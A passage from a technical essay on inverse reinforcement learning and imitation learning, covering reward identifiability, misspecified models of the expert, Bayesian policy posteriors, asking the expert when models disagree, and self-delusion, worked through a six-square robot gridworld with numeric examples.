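| B right to C | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Finishing at C | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

Going up from D is worth 4.5 more than going right under both rewards, so a Boltzmann-rational expert would behave the same way under either. But the dock is worth nothing under the shaped reward, which only penalises leaving the best route.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how many such alternatives there are. Their expert maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, so it takes every action with some probability. If π is the expert's policy, one can pick any function v of the states, and the reward

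$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)$$

will make π the best policy and v its value function. With six states and four actions, there are 24 rewards to find. The policy supplies 18 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, and six numbers remain free. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit when a decision is exactly a Bayesian update. The update shows how much more attractive one action is than another in the same context, but not how good the context is.

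Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that if β is known, a Boltzmann-rational expert's policy determines the reward except for potential-based shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. An expert that never makes mistakes reveals less about the reward, because its choices don't show how much better one action is than another.

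β is rarely known, and a larger β has the same effect as larger rewards. Putting a prior on β, as *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* does, can't separate the two, because the demonstrations constrain only their product. Any preference for one scale over another comes from the prior. The scale doesn't change which policy is best for the inferred reward, but it matters if a designer adds a separate penalty. For example, a 10-point penalty for draining the battery would outweigh an inferred penalty of 5 points but not one of 50.

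### What matters when the surroundings change

Suppose someone puts a wall between D and A. Under the true reward, crossing the puddle is worth 2.79 and is the best choice. The shaped reward leads to the same choice if the learner calculates that reward from where each move actually ends. Trying to go up now leaves the robot at D and earns 0.9 × 7.29 − 7.29, or about −0.73. Repeating this forever is worth −7.29, while crossing is worth −4.5.

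However, a learner often assigns rewards to states and actions without recording the outcome. Such a learner would have stored a reward of 0 for going up from D. With the wall in place, pushing against it forever is worth 0 and crossing is still worth −4.5, so the robot stays at D. The learned reward explains the demonstrations perfectly, but after the change the robot does no better than a clone.

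Rewards that depend on the outcome can fail in a different way. Suppose going up from D works four times in five and the learner has inferred a reward of 4 for reaching A and −16 for slipping. These average to zero, so they fit the expert's behaviour as well as the true rewards, which are both zero. If the wheels wear down and slip half the time, the average falls to −6 per attempt. The learner then values going up until it works at −4.28, although its true value is 6.63, so the robot crosses the puddle instead.

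Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the original behaviour perfectly can give that action any average reward in the new environment. The result holds only if rewards depend on the next state. A designer who knows that the rewards don't depend on it can rule out this problem, but not the one with the wall.

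Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, but not if the learner later uses the reward in a task it can end. On the six squares, adding 2 everywhere makes wandering forever worth 20, while going straight to the dock from D is worth about 14.2, so the robot would never dock.

| Change to the reward | Best policy with the original dynamics | Best policy after the dynamics change |
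|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | Same | Same |
| Adding a constant, in a task that never ends | Same | Same, unless the new task can end |
| Shaping, calculated from the actual next state | Same | Same |
| Shaping, stored as a reward for each action | Same | Can differ |
| Moving reward between outcomes of an action | Same | Can differ |

The ambiguity is therefore mostly harmless when the learner only has to act well where it was trained. But one of the main reasons to infer a reward instead of cloning behavior is to cope with change. Cao and colleagues cite a similar warning from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 against using the decision rules people followed under an old policy to predict how they will respond to a new one.

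### More environments and other kinds of feedback

The expert's choices depend on both its immediate reward and the value of the state it reaches. Observing the same expert in a second environment can separate the two, as can observing another expert with the same reward but a different discount factor γ. Suppose one option gives a reward of r immediately and v one step later, while the alternative gives no reward. With λ = 1, the log-odds of choosing the first option are r + γv. If an expert with γ = 0.9 chooses it 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2.0, which fits r = 2 and v = 0 but also many other combinations. If a second expert with the same reward but γ = 0.5 chooses it 77% of the time, the log-odds are 1.2. Subtracting gives 0.4v = 0.8, so v is 2 and r is 0.2.

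Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with the same reward are enough to determine it up to a constant, if their dynamics or discount factors differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward, apart from trivial cases. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

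With finite data, the environments also have to differ enough that small errors don't greatly change the estimate. If the discount factors in the example were 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.02 in one of the log-odds would change the estimate of v by 2. One way to look for informative differences is to choose the dynamics for each demonstration, as Villin and colleagues do.

Observing an expert with a deadline can replace observing it in a second environment. The expert's last decision depends only on immediate rewards and any known final reward, while earlier decisions also give information about later rewards. Cao and colleagues show that changes in the expert's choices as the deadline approaches can determine a reward function that stays the same over time, up to an added constant, as long as the expert can reach every state and its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

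Knowing that the reward depends only on the state also helps, though some ambiguity can remain. Suppose a corridor always leads to an office, which has no other entrance and which the robot leaves on its next move. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward in the corridor and subtracting 10 from the reward in the office does not change any decision, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

Other kinds of feedback can resolve ambiguities that demonstrations leave. In a common method, a person compares two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons can determine the reward of every possible move if the person's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. Comparing one move with doing nothing gives

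$$R(s,a,s')=\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where p is the probability that the person prefers the move. If someone prefers a step through the puddle one time in 100 and β = 1, its reward is about −4.6.

Inferring how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another from their mistakes requires many repetitions of each comparison, a known rationality parameter β and mistakes of exactly the assumed kind. Someone who never makes a mistake provides only a ranking. A learner who knows only that good beats fair and fair beats bad can't tell whether to accept a fair outcome or risk an even chance of good or bad. Comparisons of complete trajectories from the same start also leave some reward shaping undetermined. Combining two sources of data helps only if each rules out something the other allows, and most sources seem to have similar ambiguities within a single environment.

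### Separating what the expert wants from how it plans

So far, the learner has known how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a learner without that knowledge. This learner has to infer both the reward function and the planner, the paper's term for any rule that turns a reward function into a policy.

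On the six squares, all of these pairs produce the trip along the top row:

- The expert plans well, and the dock is worth 10 and the puddle −5.
- The expert always picks the plan with the lowest return, and the dock is worth −10 and the puddle 5.
- The expert takes the top row whatever the reward is, and every square is worth zero.

If the learner accepts the second pair and maximises its reward, the robot drives into the puddle and stays there. Its return is 45 under the inferred reward but −45 under the true reward. More environments don't help, because the first two experts would behave identically in all of them.

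Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue as follows:

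1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the expert's policy, which takes only a few more lines of code. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines are also enough to turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair is a planner that always returns this policy together with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that considers only the next reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else.
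3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish the true reward from its opposite.
5. The true pair is probably more complex than the policy, because it has to specify every bias and how strong it is.

The proof of the first four steps assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly, and one could invent a language in which the steps fail. The last step is a conjecture, supported in part by experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate account of one person's preferences would have to include how much such numbers influence that person, and why the influence is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree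 about which choices are biased, so there may be no short rule for inferring biases from behaviour.

Even without the conjecture, the argument shows that a learner needs some assumption about the expert that the behaviour can't confirm. Suppose the learner assigns 99% probability to the expert planning well and 1% to it planning as badly as possible for the opposite reward. After a million demonstrations, the probabilities are still 99% and 1%. That assumption is uncontroversial, and requiring the expert to do better than chance under its own reward would exclude both the reversed planner and the indifferent one. It wouldn't exclude the planner that considers only the next reward, so the learner also needs to know something about how far ahead the expert looks.

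### How accurate the model of the expert has to be

Every practical method assumes some model of how people's goals produce their behaviour, usually Boltzmann rationality, and the model is never exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the model are harmless. They treat an inferred reward as good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This holds exactly when the two rewards differ only by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward.

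They prove that a model infers the correct ranking from a different kind of expert exactly when that expert behaves as the model predicts for some reward with the same ranking as the true one. For example, if the learner assumes β = 1 but the expert has β = 2, the expert behaves like one with β = 1 and doubled rewards, so the inferred ranking is correct. If the expert is careful near the puddle and careless elsewhere, multiplying all the rewards by one number can't explain the behavior, and the ranking may be wrong.

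The inferred best policy is more robust than the full ranking. With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward, a Boltzmann learner can reproduce any set of positive action probabilities. It then infers that the expert's most frequent action in each state is the best one. If that is true, the learner finds the right policy for the original environment, even if the probabilities follow a quite different rule. The serious errors occur when the expert's most frequent action is not the best one.

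With a wall between D and A, an expert who looks only two moves ahead sees the puddle but not the dock behind it, and stays at D. If a learner knows the dock is worth 10 and assumes the expert is far-sighted, it will conclude that the puddle's penalty is more than 8.1, when it is actually 5. The robot then stays at D too, and loses the 2.79 points it could have earned by crossing. A learner that knows the expert is short-sighted, but wrongly thinks it looks only one move ahead, avoids this mistake because such an expert would stay at D for any penalty above zero.

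*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that when a person had a systematic bias, assuming Boltzmann rationality made reward inference much worse, both on random tasks and in a driving environment. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann model. When the simulated person was short-sighted, even modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of limited planning likewise matched people's judgements about goals much better than the Boltzmann baseline did.

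The theory is less settled on how fast the damage grows. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward. This can happen with rare actions. With β = 0.5, the inferred penalty is about 15 if the expert goes right from D once in 1,000 trips and about 20 if the expert does so once in 10,000, although the two probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. However, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identify assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model of the person, and they support this with simulated and human data. The two results are compatible because the linear bound applies only under those assumptions.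 When the assumptions hold, a better model of the person also guarantees a smaller worst-case error in the reward.

A mismatch between demonstrators and the model of them can also be useful. Ho and colleagues found that a standard algorithm learned more from people who were teaching than from people who were not, even though people who are teaching depart from the usual model.

When a designer knows about a bias, the simplest remedy is to put it in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work that used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases such as planning only a few steps ahead. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* suggests the less specific option of placing a prior on how far the expert's policy falls short of the best one, without assuming the Boltzmann formula.

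A learner can also estimate the planner from tasks with known rewards. A researcher could pay people to cross floors with posted penalties, measure how far ahead they plan, and use that estimate where the penalties are unknown. This assumes that people care about the payments and plan the same way in both settings. Without known rewards, a learner can start from a Boltzmann-rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour. This depends on people being close enough to rational for the adjustment to make the planner more accurate.

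### When the true reward is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the reward functions that the prior includes, even if none of them is right. A reward function with zero prior probability stays at zero regardless of the demonstrations.

Suppose the puddle on the six squares has dried up and costs nothing. The expert starts at D facing up, and turning right costs it 2.25 points of battery charge. With β at about 0.49, it goes up 75% of the time. The learner considers only rewards for squares and has two hypotheses with equal prior probability. If the puddle costs 5, the expert should go up 90% of the time, and if it costs nothing, 50% of the time. After 100 trips, 75 of them upwards, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

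$$\frac{0.9^{75}\times 0.1^{25}}{0.5^{75}\times 0.5^{25}}\approx 47.$$

| Trips | Upward trips | Probability that the puddle costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 300 | more than 0.999999 |

The learner becomes almost certain of a penalty that doesn't exist. More data makes this worse, because the posterior concentrates on whichever hypothesis predicts the expert's choices best, even if it predicts them badly. The robot will then avoid E from every direction, even where crossing it requires no turn.

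Good interval coverage doesn't rule out this failure if the test draws its true rewards from the learner's own prior, as Bajgar and colleagues did when they tested QVIRL on grids.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for a "none of these" hypothesis. In the example, this hypothesis could treat every probability of going up as equally likely. If it starts with a probability of 1% and the other two share the rest equally, it reaches about 96% after the same 100 trips. This shows that the list needs another entry, but not what the expert wants. A designer might then add a penalty for turning. However, every new kind of reward creates more ways to explain the same behaviour.

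### Checking an inferred reward

The first check is whether the inferred reward and the model of the expert together predict choices that the learner hasn't used for training. In the dried-up puddle example, the learner predicts about ten right turns in the next 100 trips, but the expert makes about 25. If the learner were correct, the expert would make at least that many right turns less than once in 50,000 sets of 100 trips.

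A behavioural clone, which predicts choices without inferring a reward, is a useful comparison for these predictions. Here, a table that records the 75% rate has an average log-probability of −0.56 per choice, and the inferred reward has −0.65. If the clone predicts much better, the model of the expert is wrong or the true reward is missing. Comparing them state by state can show where the problem is. But good predictions don't prove that the reward is right, since shaped rewards and reversed planners also predict the original behaviour perfectly.

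A practitioner should also repeat the inference with different values of β and compare the resulting decisions. If the dock is known to be worth 10 and the expert goes up from D 90% of the time, β has a large effect on the inferred penalty, and therefore on what the robot does once a wall blocks the upper route:

| Assumed β | Inferred penalty | Value of crossing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8 | −1.5 | Stay |
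| 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.9 | Cross |
| 1 | 2.4 | 5.1 | Cross |

The decision to cross is safe if β is between 0.5 and 1 but not if it could be as low as 0.25. A wrong β matters here because the known value of the dock fixes the scale of the rewards.

The inferred goal also depends on the prior. In the earlier example of an expert who avoids the puddle on all ten trips, a uniform prior on the penalty between 0 and 10 gives a posterior mean of 6.3. Raising the upper limit to 50 raises the mean to about 26. The trips provide little evidence about whether the penalty is above 10, so the prior determines any decision that depends on this. The practitioner then has to justify the limit, collect more informative demonstrations or choose a policy that is acceptable either way.

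The most informative check is to change the surroundings so that the competing explanations predict different behavior, then watch what the expert does. If the expert starts at D facing right instead of up, the penalty explanation still predicts that it will go up 90% of the time. The turning explanation predicts 25%, so a few dozen trips will be enough to distinguish them. The learner's own policy also needs testing in the changed surroundings, preferably in a simulator first, because a reward can predict the expert's behavior well and still have errors that appear only when a planner optimizes it thoroughly.

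No trial of this kind can expose a reversed planner paired with a reversed reward, because the pair predicts the same behaviour as the true planner and reward in every situation. To detect the error, someone has to show the expert what the robot would do with the inferred reward and ask whether they want that. For example, an expert who has been steering around the puddle will notice if the robot plans to park in it.

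## Keeping a posterior over the expert's policy

A learner can keep a posterior over the policies the expert may be following and use it to predict what the expert would do next. This avoids inferring the wrong reward, because the learner doesn't infer a reward.

Counting the expert's actions separately in each state gives a posterior over the expert's policy, but the counts provide no information about states the expert never visited. In those states, the learner needs either prior knowledge or a way to ask the expert what to do.

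### Favouring policies that score well in a rough model

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior*, express the prior knowledge as a rough model of the task. They had automated telephone agents in mind. A designer may not know how a good operator handles each call, but does know that both sides want to finish soon, and can give higher rewards to states near the end of a call. The prior probability of a policy π is then proportional to exp(αV(π)), where V(π) is the policy's value in the rough model and α sets the strength of the prior. The learner looks for the policy that maximises

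$$\sum_{s,a} K(s,a)\,\log \pi(a\mid s) + \alpha V(\pi),$$

where K(s,a) is the number of times the expert took action a in state s. (Their policies can also depend on the time step, which this formula leaves out.)

Suppose the expert on the six squares goes up from D three times and right once. The counts alone give a probability of 0.75 for going up. In the rough model, going up is worth 7.29 and going right 2.79, so with α = 1 the estimate rises to 0.87. If the expert goes up 30 times and right 10 times, the estimate is 0.77, because the prior matters less as data accumulates. In a square that the learner may reach but the expert never visited, the estimated policy takes the action with the highest value in the rough model.

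Syed and Schapire tested the method in random 30 × 30 mazes with obstacles in 15% of the squares. The expert followed an optimal policy, but the rough model contained only the goal, so the prior favoured walking straight through the obstacles. The prior still made the estimated policy more accurate for values of α spanning three orders of magnitude.

They compared the value-based prior with a Dirichlet prior from Price and Boutilier's work, which adds imaginary counts for the best actions in the rough model. At some settings, the Dirichlet prior was more accurate with little data but became a handicap as the data grew. The Dirichlet prior favours one particular policy, while the value-based prior treats all policies of equal value alike. The researchers designed the mazes to bring out this difference by giving every action a twin with exactly the same effect. They didn't expect their prior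 to have an advantage without the twins.

When the learner also had to estimate the transition probabilities, the value-based prior was at first worse than no prior, probably because it relied on poor estimates of the dynamics. The prior still helped when the expert's policy achieved only about 80% of the best policy's value. These results all measure the error in the estimated policy, so they don't show how much better the learner would perform the task.

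This method returns only the most probable policy it can find, which doesn't show how uncertain the learner should be. Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, approximate the whole posterior, and they don't need to observe the expert's actions. They also make no assumption that the expert acts well. The learner does have to know the dynamics, since otherwise it could explain any state change by adjusting them. Inference alternates between two steps:

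1. For each observed state change, the learner draws an action. The probability of each action is proportional to how often the current policy takes it, times the chance that it causes this change.
2. For each state, the learner draws new action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, using the prior counts plus the actions drawn in the first step.

After many repetitions, the sampled policies approximate the posterior. Suppose the robot at D again chooses between going up, which works four times in five, and dashing, which slides into E half the time. In a video of ten attempts, the robot reaches A eight times and stays at D twice. It can stay at D only after trying to go up, and ten dashes would probably have included a slide into E. With one prior count for each action, the expected probability that the expert goes up is 0.84. BCO can't combine the evidence in this way.

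### Asking when plausible experts disagree

A learner could average the policies in its posterior and act on the result. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a more cautious rule for when the expert remains available. Their learner acts in a world that never restarts, so one mistake can change everything that follows. It works like this:

1. The learner starts with a list of possible expert policies, or models, and a prior probability for each. The list may be infinite, and a model's choices may depend on the whole history.
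2. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the expert chose.
3. It ranks the models by posterior probability. A model goes on the shortlist if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
4. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
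5. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the expert to choose.

In symbols, with h for the history and Π_α for the shortlist, the learner's own action probabilities and its probability of asking are

$$\pi_L(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_\alpha}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a \pi_L(a\mid h).$$

The α here is a threshold between 0 and 1, unrelated to Syed and Schapire's α. If four models have posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and α is 0.05, the shortlist contains the first three.

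Suppose the shortlist contains two models, which give the two available actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The learner takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks the expert with probability 0.3. If the first model is correct, the second action has a total probability of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with 0.1 if the expert made every decision. Averaging the two models equally would have given 0.25.

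As long as the true expert is on the shortlist, no action can be more than 1 + θ times as probable as it would be if the expert were in charge, so an action the expert would never take has probability zero.

The answers also reduce the disagreement. If the two models start out equally probable, the first is correct, and the same choice keeps coming up, the second model's probability drops below α = 0.01 after roughly 20 answers. This takes about 70 decisions, and the learner then no longer needs to ask.

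### What the theorems imply in practice

Cohen and colleagues prove that queries become rarer. If w is the prior probability of the true expert's policy and |A| is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big]\le S,\qquad S=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must tend to zero, but the learner may never stop asking completely. A probability that falls as 1/√t would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 200 queries in the first 10,000 decisions and 2,000 in the first million.

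The probability that the true expert ever drops off the shortlist is at most α/w. While it stays on, the learner's action probabilities converge to the expert's, and events that would be very unlikely under the expert stay unlikely. If an event in the first t steps would have probability p with the expert in charge, the probability that it happens while the expert is on the shortlist is at most

$$\frac{t^2S}{\Big(\log\frac{t^2S}{27p}-3\log\log\big(1+\tfrac{t^{2/3}S^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\big)\Big)^3}.$$

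These theorems assume that the true expert is one of the models, and they are informative only if α is well below w. The bound on unlikely events also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A list of all possible programs would in effect require unlimited computation, though the theorems don't formally assume it. The learner becomes computable if the list includes only programs that run in linear time, as Cohen and colleagues note, but it is still far from practical.

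Both bounds are also numerically weak. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the expert stays on the shortlist with a probability of at least 90%, and S is about 4.8 trillion. The first bound would then allow a learner to ask the expert on one decision in ten for more than four quadrillion decisions. Over 1,000 steps, the second bound falls below 1% only for events that have a probability of less than about 1 in 10^(3.4 million) under the expert's policy.

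The guarantee is much more useful for things that the expert would never do. They can happen only if the expert drops off the shortlist, so their total probability is at most α/w, however long the learner runs. A smaller α lowers this bound but leads to more queries, and choosing α requires an estimate of w. Starting with ordinary demonstrations can help, because they usually raise the probability of the true expert before the learner begins to act.

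In a small simulation, the learner asked far less than the theorem allows. It took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The learner's list contained 531,441 models. Over 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times, for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this simulation. However, the true expert was on the list, and the clients' requests didn't depend on earlier recommendations, so the learner's own recommendations couldn't lead it into unfamiliar situations.

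If the true expert isn't on the list, the models can agree and still be wrong. In a new situation, they may all give (0.9, 0.1) where the expert would choose with probabilities (0.2, 0.8), and the learner wouldn't ask. Cohen and colleagues accept that it is often unrealistic to assume the expert is on the list. A practical system would probably replace the list with several neural networks. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which asking when such networks disagreed made the learner more robust. Before relying on this, one should check that the networks disagree in situations unlike their training data.

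### When the expert knows something the learner can't see

Updating only on the expert's actions also prevents an error that *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls self-delusion. If the expert knows a hidden fact, its actions are evidence about that fact, but the learner's own actions aren't, because the learner chose them without knowing the fact. A learner that treats both kinds of action alike will come to believe its own guesses. In causal confusion, the clone mistakes the cause of the expert's actions, but self-delusion can affect even a learner that predicts the expert perfectly.

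Suppose the dock is behind one of two doors, each with probability one half. The expert knows which door is correct and chooses it nine times in ten. After each choice, a light turns green for the correct door or red for the wrong one, but it shows the wrong colour three times in ten. The learner knows all these probabilities but not where the dock is. It chooses left at random and gets a red light, then chooses left again and gets another.

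| Probability that the dock is on the left | Own actions treated as evidence | Own actions ignored as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After choosing left | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After the first red light | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| After choosing left again and a second red light | 0.94 | 0.16 |

In the middle column, each choice of left multiplies the odds in favor of left by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each red light multiplies them by only 3/7. After two failures, this learner is therefore almost certain that left is correct. It will choose left a third time with probability 0.85, compared with 0.22 for the learner in the last column.

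The remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, written do(a) in causal inference. For a hidden fact x, actions a and observations o, the two posteriors are

$$P(x\mid a,o)\propto P(x)\prod_t P(a_t\mid x)\,P(o_t\mid x,a_t),\qquad P(x\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(x)\prod_t P(o_t\mid x,a_t).$$

The second posterior leaves out the probability that the expert would have taken each action, but the learner still learns from the results of its actions. To act, the learner can draw a value of x from this posterior and do what the expert would do if x had that value.

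Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice among five slot machines, where the expert picks the best machine 60% of the time. They ran each kind of learner three times for 20 rounds. The learner that treated its own actions as evidence kept returning to a wrong machine in two of the three runs. The learner that treated them as interventions explored more and found the best machine in all three.

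A neural network doesn't usually have an explicit formula with a term to remove, so the training has to change instead. In counterfactual teaching, as Ortega and colleagues call it, the learner acts and the expert then reveals what it would have done at that point. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the history continues with the learner's action. DAgger also collects the expert's actions as labels, but in its setting they matter less as the learner gets better at copying the expert. When a fact is hidden from the learner, the labels are necessary however accurate the learner is.

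Cohen and colleagues' learner would also do well at the two doors, as long as the dock stays where it is. It starts with one model for each door, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and asks the expert four times in five. But if the dock moves at random after every choice, the expert's choices look like coin tosses to the learner. A single model with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) fits them perfectly, so the learner stops asking and is wrong half the time. The bound on unlikely events doesn't apply here, because a door chosen by the expert is right more often than the same door chosen by the learner.

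### Experiments on self-delusion

In the two-door example, a deluded learner that firmly believes in the wrong door chooses it 90% of the time, as the expert would if that door were right. On average, these choices strengthen the belief exactly as fast as a light that is right 90% of the time weakens it. The learner therefore eventually corrects its belief if the light is more reliable than the expert, and stays wrong if the light is less reliable.

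*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) found similarly sharp transitions with five options. The experiments varied the error rates of the expert and the feedback and let each learner choose 2,000 times. Learners that treated their own actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The others could go from success to failure with a slight change in either error rate. When they failed, they repeated their first choice indefinitely and were right only one time in five.

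The same researchers tested behavioural cloning and DAgger on simulated bodies that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. In one task, the learner observed only whether it was above or below that speed, and in the other it observed the target speed after 200 steps. Behavioural cloning performed worse when given five steps of history. DAgger didn't decline sharply with the same history, and after enough time it predicted the expert's actions better than it did without history. Swamy and colleagues' theory also covers methods such as GAIL, in which the learner practises without querying the expert.

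Training a network on its own games can correct the delusion without giving it the expert's information. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on games in which an expert opens a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, while the other five change, and only the expert knows their settings. The lock always opened for the expert, so the network predicted that it would open after its own guesses too. They then trained the network on its own games, with failures marked as failures. The KL divergence between its predictions and the true outcomes fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no information about the five changing settings.

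Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, in which a learner treats its own action as evidence of its skill. Suppose the demonstrations come from people who play a three-turn card game at random, and the learner copies the choices of those who won. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so the learner does so one time in three, even though it would always follow a diamond with two more and win. Repeatedly retraining it on its own winning games raises the probability of starting with a diamond to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

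The problem is harder when only recordings of the expert remain. If the learner chooses left where the recorded expert chose right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. In another recording that starts with left, the dock may be somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) argues that suitable recordings are enough to solve it. Its method infers the hidden fact behind each recording and fits separate models of the dynamics and the expert's policy. The learner can then avoid treating its own actions as evidence about the hidden fact.

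Many tasks may not need any of these remedies. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations are informative enough about the hidden fact. It matters more when feedback is rare or ambiguous. For example, a language model that guesses who wrote a paper may treat the guess as fact in its next sentence.

### What the learner gives up

A learner that predicts the expert's actions also copies the expert's mistakes and shares the expert's limits. If the expert brakes too late once in 1,000 stops, an accurate learner will too, and a thousand copies of it will together make the mistake a thousand times as often. If a wall blocks the usual route and the expert isn't there to ask, the learner has no goal it can use to plan another route.

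In return, a policy learner doesn't act on a wrongly inferred goal. In the dried-up puddle example, the reward learner inferred a penalty that didn't exist. A policy learner goes up from D 75% of the time when it starts facing up, as the expert does, and draws no conclusion about other directions. It also can't find a plan that scores well under a mistaken reward but that the expert would never have considered, such as parking in the puddle.

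A value-based prior removes part of this protection. An error in the rough model hardly matters in states where the expert left plenty of data, but in states that the expert avoided, the learner follows the rough model, so a wrong reward there can do as much harm as a wrong reward inferred by IRL.
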